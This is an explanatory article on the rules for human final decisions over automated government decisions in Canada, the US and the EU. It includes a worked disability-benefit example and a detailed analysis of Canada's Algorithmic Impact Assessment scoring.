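# When a human must make the final decision: impact-based rules in Canada and the US, and what they suggest for the EU AI Act

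## The three sets of rules and the moments when a human can step in

Government agencies use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, a permit or a visa. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This definition doesn't specify when the person must act, and governments have set different rules on this.

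The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to grade each system on four levels of impact, and a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the federal government. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies run, sets a single threshold. Above it, agencies must provide human oversight, a fail-safe (a mechanism that limits harm when no person can step in at once) and a route of appeal, but they largely have to work out for themselves which decisions a person must review before they take effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but it is debatable how far it specifies when a human must decide.

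### An agency with 10,000 renewals a year

An invented case helps show how the rules differ. A national agency pays a disability benefit, and 10,000 recipients come up for renewal every year. Today a caseworker spends about half an hour reading each file and deciding whether payment continues. The file holds the earlier award, medical reports and a statement of income. If the caseworker refuses renewal, payment stops from the following month. The recipient can appeal, but this takes about four months, and the agency pays nothing in the meantime.

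The agency wants a model, trained on past renewals, to take over part of this work. It is deciding whether to let the model make the decision, with the letter going out without anyone reading the file, or to have the model recommend renewal or refusal and a caseworker decide. The agency has not yet built or bought anything. The facts are the same whether the agency is in Ottawa, Washington or an EU capital.

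### Before use, before effect, after effect

People can step in before the agency uses the system, when they approve it, limit what it may do and set its thresholds. A manager at the benefit agency might decide that the model can renew any file that scores above 0.8 and must pass the rest to a caseworker. The manager has then decided thousands of renewals without opening any of the files.

Prior review comes later, after the model has produced an output about a particular recipient but before that output affects the person. The caseworker opens the file, looks at the recommendation and either agrees with it or overrides it with a different decision. The strictest form of prior review is a human final decision, in which nothing takes effect until a person has made the decision, whatever the system recommended. In a weaker form, a refusal letter might go out automatically after 48 hours unless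 a caseworker stops it. The caseworker still has a chance to review the case first, but could miss that chance in a busy week.

Later review happens after the decision has taken effect. It includes appeals, which a recipient starts and which usually concern a single file, and monitoring, in which the agency looks at outcomes in bulk. The two miss different errors. Appeals miss errors that affect recipients who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal. Monitoring may show that the model refuses too many people with a certain condition, but no one's payment restarts until someone acts on the finding. Canadian departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

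Lawyers and engineers often call these moments "ex ante", "real-time" and "ex post", but they use the terms inconsistently. The terms can be relative to either the launch of the system or an individual decision. A caseworker's check of a renewal before it is decided is ex post relative to the launch but ex ante relative to the decision. The EDPS paper uses both reference points. In it, "ex-ante" means before deployment, "real-time" oversight includes the chance to intervene before an output takes effect, and audits are "post-decision". It is clearer to speak of approval *before use*, *prior review* of a single decision before it takes effect, and *later review* once it has.

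Official descriptions can also leave the timing of human review unclear. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists several ways in which a decision can be partly automated. In one of them, the system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it. This description doesn't specify whether the officer sees the decision before the letter goes out or a month later. That timing can determine whether the recipient faces a delay or loses a payment.

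### Why the moment might depend on impact

Prior review takes a lot of staff time because caseworkers must check every file, including those where the model's output was correct. At half an hour each, 10,000 renewals take 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three full-time caseworkers, and every recipient waits until someone reaches their file. Later review takes staff time only on the files that people contest or auditors sample. The burden then falls mainly on people who received a wrong decision, because they have to live with it until somebody corrects it.

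A rough calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one file, $p$ the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, $q$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $H$ the harm from an error that later review would come too late to prevent. Prior review of every file is worth its cost when

$$p \times q \times H > c$$

If the model is wrong on two files in a hundred and caseworkers notice half of its errors, they must read 100 files, which takes 50 hours, for each error they stop. That time may well be justified if it spares a disabled person four months without the benefit. It would not be justified if the typical error were a letter in the wrong language, which a phone call can fix.

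$H$ accounts for reversibility. After a successful appeal, the agency can pay what it owes, but back payment does not undo an eviction in the third month. The Treasury Board describes effects as often reversible and brief at its lowest impact level, and irreversible and perpetual at its highest. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also counts duration and reversibility among the factors that raise or lower a system's impact level, and notes that human involvement increases at higher levels. The EDPS similarly regards the period before an output takes effect as potentially the most important for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm.

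Reserving the human final decision for high-impact systems has a legal justification as well as an economic one. Canadian administrative law already requires more procedural fairness when a decision matters more to the person concerned, and the directive's definition of procedural fairness repeats that principle. The rule extends to software a principle that already applies to officials.

A rule could also use criteria other than impact. Higher impact raises $H$ but not $q$: if caseworkers approve every recommendation, prior review achieves nothing, however much is at stake. An agency also cannot tell from a system's impact which files are likely to be wrong. The EDPS suggests that a welfare eligibility system should alert a person, and hand over control where necessary, when a case does not fit the usual criteria, for instance when income records conflict with the income the applicant declared.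 Such referrals would direct the agency's time to cases where $p$ is high. But the EDPS also warns that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own capabilities, so the model may fail to flag a file that badly needs human review. A rule based on impact does not depend on the model detecting its own errors, which is probably the best argument for having one.

If payments lapse while files wait in a queue, prior review causes the kind of harm it should prevent, and having fewer caseworkers makes the queue longer. This is a concern in Canada. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the federal government plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while it remains on course to cut the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. A rule that requires a caseworker for every file would conflict with those cuts.

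### Who issued the rules, whom they bind and what happens on breach

**Canada's directive.** The Treasury Board launched the directive in March 2019 and required new systems to comply from April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and, most recently, June 2025, when the aims included more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI. The directive is an internal instruction that binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding statute, or officers who answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. It covers systems that only make recommendations as well as systems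 that make decisions, whether or not they use AI.

A department that breaks the directive answers to its own deputy head (the senior civil servant in charge) and to the Treasury Board, which can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010) sets out the possible measures. The mildest is a conversation among officials, followed by written commitments and imposed corrections. The most severe are suspension of an institution's operations by the Treasury Board and dismissal of an official. Before choosing, a deputy head weighs the harm, any earlier breaches and whether the breach was deliberate. These measures are internal to government and do not directly help a person whose benefit has stopped. For that person, the directive requires the department to offer whatever routes of challenge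 are already available.

**The OMB memoranda.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced that memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Congress had ordered guidance of this kind in two statutes, so an administration can rewrite the memorandum but cannot do without one. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity between the two texts than the change of president would suggest. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working in the White House.) M-25-21 binds executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, but its definition of an agency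 excludes the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission. It also does not apply to AI in national security systems.

The stricter duties apply to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An agency that does not meet them must stop using the AI until it does, unless its Chief AI Officer, a post that both memoranda require, has waived the requirement. On paper, this is a more drastic sanction than any that Canada's compliance framework prescribes in advance, but it depends heavily on the agency's willingness to apply it to itself. Agencies report to OMB and publish inventories of their AI uses, but a footnote in M-25-21 states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. A recipient who wants to challenge a refusal has to rely on benefits law or some other statute.

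**The EU AI Act.** The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It is legislation and applies directly in every member state. It places duties on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one. Either can be a private firm or a public authority, so the same article can apply to a bank and a benefits office. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for providers and deployers who fail in their main duties. The limit for a large company is usually the higher of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies, so the penalty for a benefits office may differ between countries.

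Legislation also takes longer to change than an instruction. A new administration replaced the 2024 OMB memorandum after barely a year. In the EU, the package of amendments that postponed some of the Act's deadlines needed votes in both the Parliament and the Council. *The AI Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, dates the proposal to November 2025, the votes to June 2026 and the signature to 8 July 2026. The duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

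## How Canada scores a system's impact

A Canadian department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to find out whether a human must make the final decision. The answers are scored, and the percentage of available points determines which of four impact levels applies. Only Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision, so the line between Levels II and III, at about half of the available points, matters most to someone whose benefit depends on the result.

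The department scores its own system by completing the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result shows which requirements the project will have to meet. It completes the questionnaire again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers describe what the team built, and publishes this later version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to involve lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists, and not to leave the work to one person. The tool's web page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes. Anyone can open the tool and try out answers as often as they like, and the government does not see what they enter.

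### Points, percentages and levels

The version in force in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk in six areas, worth up to 169 points in total. The examples in the last column come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which sets out the revised questions.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
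|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, equity-denied groups among the clients, exposure to fraud |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who built and configured it, whether a manual alternative exists |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Secrecy, difficulty of explanation, use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field of government in which the decision falls |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Reversibility, duration, effects on rights, health and income |
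| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, number of sources, free text, bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The sum of these points is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risks. Consultations account for 10 of these points, and the other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as an audit trail or a route of appeal.

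The two scores combine in a simple way. Let $R$ be the raw impact score and $M$ the mitigation score. The current score $S$, which determines the level, is

$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85 \times R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

A department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6. The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: 0 to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 per cent is Level II, 51 to 75 per cent is Level III and 76 to 100 per cent is Level IV.

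Readers can look up how many points each answer adds in the tool's open source code. According to the code's introductory notes (the Government of Canada's *aia eia js*), each answer's label ends in its number of points. In the notes' example, "Yes" is labelled "item1-3" and adds three points, while "No" is labelled "item2-0" and adds none. The reasons for these weights are harder to find, because the official explanation gives only the general principle that a question's weight reflects the risk it introduces or mitigates.

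### A severe impact is not enough for Level III

Suppose that a system receives the worst possible answers about its effects. It gets all 52 points for impact and all 8 for decision, and none in the other four areas. Its raw score is 60, and

$$\frac{60}{169} \approx 36\%$$

This is Level II, so the directive would let the system decide without a human even if its effects were irreversible, perpetual and very high on every scale. To reach Level III, it would need about 26 more points for its data, its algorithm or the circumstances of the project.

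No real system would score exactly like this, because almost any system gets points for its data. The example is also too generous in the decision area, which consists of a single question with eight categories, such as social assistance, licensing and public safety. Respondents tick all that apply, and the maximum of 8 suggests one point per category. A system that makes only one kind of decision would then get one point, and its total for impact and decision could not exceed 53, or 31 per cent.

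It is just as odd that a technically complicated system that uses a lot of sensitive data could require a human to make the final decision, even if its decisions mattered little to anyone. Full marks for data, system and algorithm alone add up to 87 points, or 51 per cent, which is Level III.

Counting technical features is defensible because a system that draws on many sources and that nobody can easily explain is more likely to be wrong, and its errors are harder to find. In the terms of the earlier calculation, points for data and algorithm roughly indicate $p$, the share of wrong outputs, and points for impact indicate $H$, the harm from an error. But prior review is worthwhile when the *product* of these quantities is large, and the questionnaire adds them. A very large $H$ can justify review by a caseworker even when errors are rare, yet low scores for data and algorithm can keep such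 a system below the line. The level depends only on the total, with no minimum for systems whose errors could be very harmful. Adding a minimum would solve this. For example, any system with a "very high" answer on health or rights would start at Level III.

Redesigning the questionnaire did not fix the problem. In an earlier version, also described by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 42 of the 126 points were for impact and 7 were for decision. The same hypothetical system would have scored 49 of 126, or 39 per cent. The newer version has more questions about the algorithm and the system, so the impact questions count for slightly less of the total.

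### How 62 mitigation points can remove the human decision

Now take a system with a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, so the system is at Level III and a human must make the final decision. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent:

$$0.85 \times 90 = 76.5 \qquad \frac{76.5}{169} \approx 45\%$$

The system is now at Level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the score would have stayed at 90 and the system at Level III, because the 13.5-point reduction applies only once the system has at least 62.

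The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II when the raw score is above half of 169 and 85 per cent of it is not:

$$84.5 < R \leq 99.4$$

In whole points, that means scores from 85 to 99. The exact range depends on rounding, because the official brackets jump from 50 to 51 per cent. The range is 86 to 100 if the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, and 87 to 101 if it drops the decimals. Neither the official explanation nor the introductory notes to the code specify the method. A department with a raw score of 85, 86, 100 or 101 should therefore rely on the level that the online tool displays, not on its own arithmetic. Scores from 87 to 99 drop to Level II under all three readings. Level III covers 42 possible raw scores, and the deduction brings 15 of them down to Level II.

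A Level IV system can also drop to Level III, but a human must still make the final decision there. A system with all 169 points would keep 85 per cent of them after the deduction and remain at Level IV.

A department can earn the 62 points through several kinds of measures. Some make errors less likely, such as testing the data for bias, and others help officials notice errors, such as training on automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). A route of appeal also counts, although it begins to help a disability recipient only after the payment has stopped. Publishing the process for testing data can earn points too, but it does nothing for an individual case. Because the score is a single total, a department can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. It could consult nobody, lose all 10 points for consultations and still qualify with the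 other 67.

A deduction for good practice is easy to justify as an incentive, and if the measures lower the error rate, fewer files need prior review. But the deduction is the same whichever measures the department has taken. A department with excellent privacy safeguards and a mediocre model gets the same 15 per cent as one that has halved its model's errors.

Answers to the mitigation questions can affect a project's impact level because they are part of the questionnaire used to assign it. The directive then requires measures based on that level, and carrying them out does not change it. In its official explanation, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes of these measures that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". For example, a Level III project remains at Level III after the department appoints caseworkers and commissions a peer review.

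But the level can change when the department completes a new assessment, and it must complete at least one more before production. That assessment counts any improvement the required measures have made to the department's answers to the mitigation questions. Suppose the project with 90 raw points had 58 mitigation points at the design stage. While preparing for Level III, the department trains its staff, improves its records of changes to the model and gains four more points. The second assessment then puts the project at Level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision, and it has broken no rule.

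The wording of the mitigation questions also changes, from what the department *will* do at the design stage to what it *has* done at the implementation stage. A project's first impact level can therefore depend partly on its plans. The assessment before production should catch plans that were not carried out, if respondents answer the questions again rather than reuse their earlier answers.

### The benefit agency's score

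To score the disability benefit model, we assume that the agency is a Canadian federal department, builds the model itself and wants the model to decide renewals without a caseworker. We also assume that a question with four graded options gives 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. The other figures in the table are estimates, based where possible on the points in a published assessment of an employment insurance model.

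| Risk area | Estimated points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 of 22 | Disabled clients, existing complaints about appeals, some risk of fraud |
| System | 5 of 17 | Built in-house, with clear responsibility for it |
| Algorithm | 9 of 15 | Learns from past renewals, is hard to explain, uses disability as a factor |
| Decision | 1 of 8 | Social assistance only |
| Impact | 33 of 52 | Loss of income for months, with effects on health and housing |
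| Data | 32 of 55 | Medical records, several sources, free text, links to other systems |
| Total | 92 of 169 | 54%, Level III |

Eight graded questions account for 21 of the 33 impact points. The effects of a refusal are difficult to reverse (3 points) and last for months (2). They are moderate for rights (2), high for dignity and privacy (3) and for health (3), very high for the recipient's finances (4), and negligible for the environment (1). A wrongful exclusion by the system would have a high impact (3). The other 12 points come from factors such as full automation, the need for judgment and the number of clients affected.

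At 92 points, the agency must have a caseworker make the final decision on each renewal. If it earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and it may let the model decide. An agency with a competent project team and good records might well qualify for this deduction.

The estimate could easily be wrong by several points, and a score eight points lower would put the model at Level II without any deduction. A more lenient respondent might call the loss of income "high" instead of "very high", the effect on health "moderate", and the refusal "likely reversible" because the agency pays arrears. Each of these answers is defensible, and together they would lower the score by three points.

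The agency's original choice between a model that decides and one that recommends makes surprisingly little difference to the score. Partial automation added two points in the employment insurance assessment. If full automation adds four, a model that only recommends would score 90 instead of 92. This makes some sense, since the level should determine how much human involvement the agency needs, not simply give credit for the involvement it already plans. But it also means that an agency using a model that only recommends has no obligation to keep the caseworker at Level II.

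### When nobody knows the answer

Under the official instructions, an agency that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since an agency that cannot confirm it has an audit trail gets no points for one. It is not cautious for the risk questions, where an agency that knows less gets a lower risk score.

The benefit agency would face this problem from the start, because it first completes the questionnaire before building anything. Suppose it lacks four of the 65 answers: how reversible a wrong refusal is, how refusals affect recipients' health, how they affect recipients' dignity and privacy, and what happens to people whom the model wrongly excludes. Each of these questions scored three points in the estimate but scores only one under the instruction. The total therefore drops from 92 to 84, which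 is just under 50 per cent and brings the model down to Level II.

The 2025 revisions to the questions soften the instruction somewhat. Respondents can now answer "unsure" when they do not know whether the training data is representative or biased, but they must explain why. The questions on reversibility and health still have only the four graded options. In the impact questions, respondents previously chose what the impact "will likely be" and now choose the impact that a decision "could have". A respondent who knows that serious harm is possible, but not how likely it is, now has a reason to choose a higher option.

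The assessment before production should fill many of the gaps, and departments must also review their assessments on a schedule. But an agency may learn how refusals affect people's health only after it has refused them, and by then it has designed its process around the lower level. The official guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, so a system wrongly placed at Level II may also be reviewed less often.

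Requiring departments to choose the *highest* score when they are unsure would give them a reason to find out the answer. It would also push many early projects into Level III before anyone had examined them, and might lead a few teams to claim more certainty than they have. A compromise would be to accept the lowest score for uncertain answers at the design stage and reject it before production, when the department should have evidence.

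### A real case: recalculating employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one department answered the assessment's questions. The department pays employment insurance, and its officers may have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives. This has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and the figure passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on older claims that were terminated or dormant. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the items where the model predicts no change and assign the rest to officers.

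The model had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. The department appears to have used the earlier 126-point scale, on which 30 is 24 per cent. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, which required 37 out of 46 on that scale, so the current score was also 30.

Data questions accounted for 18 of the 30 points. Using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems added four points each. The answers on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment were all "little to no impact", which scored one point each. The model's data therefore affected its score much more than its social consequences did.

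Some of the department's answers are hard to accept. It says the model is 90 per cent accurate in identifying unchanged claims, and that in the worst case the model would classify a claim as unchanged when the person is due a higher benefit. Yet it rates the economic impact at the lowest level and does not estimate how many people this error would affect. Officers check a random sample of the claims classified as unchanged, and they recalculate a claim if the person inquires. Someone who does not know about the underpayment, and whose claim is not in the sample, may never receive the money.

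The explanations are also thin. The department uses a single paragraph about smaller backlogs and better use of officers' time to explain why the effects are reversible and brief, and why the impact on rights, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy is low, but the paragraph addresses none of these subjects. Two of the department's answers also seem to contradict each other. In the risk section it states that the model interfaces with other IT systems, but in the mitigation section it takes a point for a closed system with no connections to any other.

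Better answers might have raised the level, but probably not enough to change the role of humans. Rating three of the effects "moderate" would have added the three points needed for Level II, but Level III began at about 64 points, more than twice the model's score. A light rule may be appropriate for most of these claims, because a typical error affects an adjustment to an old claim and not someone's whole income, but the assessment fails to show this. At Level I, the directive also requires no peer review or special approval to operate the system, so a low score removes two chances for someone outside the project to question the answers.

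### What the published assessments are good for

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. One, from Veterans Affairs, covered automation to support disability benefit decisions, which is close to the invented case here. The 22 assessments are few compared with the 409 systems in the federal AI Register, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines, but many of those systems need no assessment because they do not make or support decisions about individuals.

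Kaye interviewed two of the officials responsible for the tool, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall. Hall defended the scoring as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the system's risk. The team sets each question's points by comparing its significance with that of the other questions, and adjusts the points as it adds new ones. Deshaies thought the assessments had improved over five years but accepted that their quality varied. Departments do not have to work with his team, and IT staff often completed the early assessments without involving anyone who understood the legal or social effects. Both officials thought assessments improved when lawyers and experts in the relevant field took part.

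Kaye warns that a score can create risks of its own when people misread it or when the guidance is poor. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the tool uses different ranges of points for different questions without giving the criteria, and some of the scores appear contradictory. The paper also objects that single questions combine several rights. In the benefit case, the agency must choose one option to cover both the privacy of medical records and possible discrimination against people with a particular condition, even if both risks are serious. The paper also finds it unclear how the tool combines the risk and mitigation scores. This criticism is weaker, because the official explanation gives the formula, though it offers no reason for choosing 80 and 15 per cent.

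*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) compares several such questionnaires and notes that only the Canadian one scores answers as the respondent enters them. A team can use the running score to find that a data source it hardly needs is adding four points, and drop the source. But it can also find which answer is keeping the project out of Level II, and change that answer without changing the project. The tool can't detect the difference, so the quality of the result depends on someone else reading the answers.

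Outsiders can dispute an assessment if it is published early enough. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommended in its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* that departments publish the assessment before a system goes into production. Outsiders can see the weak explanations in the employment insurance assessment only because the department published every answer with its points. A senior official's unpublished judgment that the model was "low risk" would have been no more accurate and much harder to dispute.

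For people affected by these systems, the accompanying documents can be more useful than the level. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the assessment process, told Kaye that the immigration department once published an unusually full set for a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme, including an analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers learned from these documents that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influence how the tool categorises an applicant. Tao had previously tried to obtain such analyses through formal requests, with little success.

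## What a human must do at each Canadian impact level

The directive requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This requirement is in one row of Appendix C, a table of a department's duties at each impact level. The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme is responsible for meeting these duties, unless the deputy head names someone else.

In this row, the four levels have only two different requirements. A system that scores 55 per cent on the questionnaire needs the same human involvement in each decision as one that scores 95 per cent. Level IV differs from Level III mainly in who approves the system and how many experts examine it.

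### The wording from 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, the directive has required a human to make the final decision at the upper two levels, and the 2021 and 2023 amendments did not change that rule. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments extended the directive to services inside government and required departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer review findings before launching a system.

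In November 2024, during the fourth review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for comments on a new version of the human involvement row. The table compares the Secretariat's 2023 text with the proposal in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Version | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 text | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | People must intervene at specific points during the process. A human must make the final decision. |
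| November 2024 proposal | The system may decide or assess without direct human involvement. People take part in quality assurance and can override its decisions. | A human must make the final decision, and the process must include clearly defined human involvement. People review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them. |

The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The amended directive includes some of the changes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed. Officials must now approve an assessment when they review it, for instance, which the 2023 text did not require. Some subsection numbers differ from the proposal. The Secretariat's May 2026 explanation of the questionnaire cites 6.3.12 for the duty to consult lawyers,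 which was 6.3.10 in the proposal, and 6.3.8 for the gender-based analysis, which was 6.3.7. Provisions in this part of the directive were evidently added or split after the consultation.

The same explanation confirms that human involvement still increases with the impact level, but it does not reproduce the row. The new sentences about quality assurance, accuracy and overrides are therefore best treated as a proposal until an official has checked them against the current Appendix C. The requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV is better supported. It appears in both versions, and *Law at the Speed of AI* still gives it as the Canadian rule in November 2026, although it cites the 2023 text.

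According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the new wording for Levels I and II was meant to clarify that people still handle quality assurance and overrides when the system decides. Departments already had to test their systems and monitor outcomes, so the main addition is the power to override.

The proposal doesn't specify when an override must be possible, so reversing a refusal three months after the payment stopped would count as much as stopping the refusal letter before it is sent. It also doesn't make clear how the caseworker would learn of the error. The Secretariat's consultation slides include a phrase about notifying people when the system produces undesirable outputs, but the full proposed text omits it. Without a notification, the caseworker would learn of the error only if somebody complained or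 the file was included in a sample.

The proposed change at Levels III and IV is more substantial. Under the 2023 text, a human must make the final decision, but the row doesn't specify how. A caseworker who signs 60 refusals in a morning without opening a file has arguably complied. The proposal would require the caseworker to review the output for accuracy and appropriateness. An output can be accurate without being appropriate. For example, a model might correctly find that a recipient sent no medical report by the deadline, but refusing renewal on that ground would be inappropriate if the recipient had spent the month in hospital.

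The proposal would replace "specific human intervention points" with "clearly defined human involvement", which may be weaker. An auditor can look for intervention points on a diagram of the process and ask who was there and what they could do, but a paragraph in a manual could be enough to satisfy the new wording.

### Training, approval, explanations and records of overrides

The next table lists the other rows of Appendix C that most directly affect the human's role.

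| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 2023 text | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |
| Training, proposal | Use and explanation of the system at a high level | Same as Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Same as Level III |
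| Approval to operate, 2023 text | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Approval to operate, proposal | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Peer review, both versions | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |

Approval to operate comes before a system is used, so a caseworker must still decide each case at Levels III and IV. At Level IV, the approval comes from the Treasury Board, which is outside the department. This could be a serious check because the Board can refuse the system altogether, but its ministers will never see an individual file.

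Under the 2023 text, staff who work with a Level II system receive documentation but don't have to take a course. The proposal would train every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system, at all four levels. It would also drop the Level IV requirement to verify that staff completed their training, and the consultation slides give no reason for this. Neither version requires caseworkers to practise on files where the output is wrong, though spotting wrong output is probably the skill they need most for their review.

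From Level II upwards, the 2023 text entitles clients to a meaningful explanation of any decision that denies them a benefit or service. The proposal would also require an explanation of how officers used the system's output. In the benefit case, a refusal letter might then explain that the model recommended refusal because the latest medical report was two years old, and that the caseworker agreed after finding no newer one. A recipient who had sent a newer report in March could tell from this that the caseworker had not seen it, but could not tell that from a letter stating only that an officer had considered all the evidence.

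Approved clients receive no individual explanation under this rule. That is reasonable for most people, but someone whose benefit continues at too low a rate might never learn that a model was used in the decision.

The proposal would also require departments to record client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented this as a protection for people with disabilities, because it would oblige departments to document system failures. Suppose caseworkers override 40 refusals in a month, and 30 of those concern recipients with the same fluctuating condition. The agency then knows which part of the model to examine and can review earlier refusals of the same kind.

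An override record lists only the cases in which caseworkers rejected a recommendation. If they override five recommendations out of 10,000, the model may be excellent, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. The agency would have to check some of the accepted recommendations to find out which.

### What counts as a final decision

The directive defines an "administrative decision" as one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not define a "final decision".

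At Levels III and IV, a person must do something in the individual case. Legal responsibility is not enough, because an official is legally responsible for the decision whatever the software did. If that were sufficient, even a fully automated decision at Level I would count as made by a human, and the row would not distinguish the lower levels from the upper ones.

Reviewing the system's decision may not be enough either. The Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope lists officers' review of a system's final decision separately from an arrangement in which the system makes an intermediate decision and an officer makes the final one. This suggests that reviewing a decision is different from making the final one. The guide explains which systems the directive covers and was not written to interpret Appendix C, so the list does not prove this. But the distinction fits the ordinary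 meaning of the words, because a person making a decision has to choose an outcome, while a reviewer can leave an existing outcome in place.

The 2023 text also requires intervention points, in the plural, during the decision-making process, in addition to the human final decision. If a signature at the end satisfied both conditions, the requirement for intervention points would be redundant, so the better reading is that someone should be able to step in earlier as well. At the benefit agency, a caseworker might confirm the facts that the model has extracted from the medical reports before it uses them to produce a recommendation, because a misread diagnosis is harder to notice once the recommendation is on the screen.

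General administrative law supports the same conclusion. Canadian courts have long held that an official with discretion may not treat a guideline as binding, because the legislature gave the official the choice. The same reasoning suggests that the official may not treat a model's recommendation as binding either. If a manager forbids caseworkers to depart from the model's recommendations, or penalises them whenever they do, the caseworkers do little more than sign the decisions.

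These arguments suggest a minimum for Levels III and IV:

- nothing takes effect unless a person acts
- the person has the authority and the information to reach a different outcome
- the person considers the individual case

The first condition is clear from the directive, and the second follows fairly easily from it. The third is the most open to dispute under the 2023 text, though the proposed review for accuracy and appropriateness would largely settle that dispute.

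According to the record on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for an acceptable standard when they tried to implement it, but that nobody had developed one. A department can therefore know that a human must make the final decision and still have to work out how much attention that person must give to each file.

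### A signature does not take a system out of scope

A department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision, because the directive also covers systems that only make recommendations. The Government of Canada confirms in its guide that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, one that summarises a client's information for an officer, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action.

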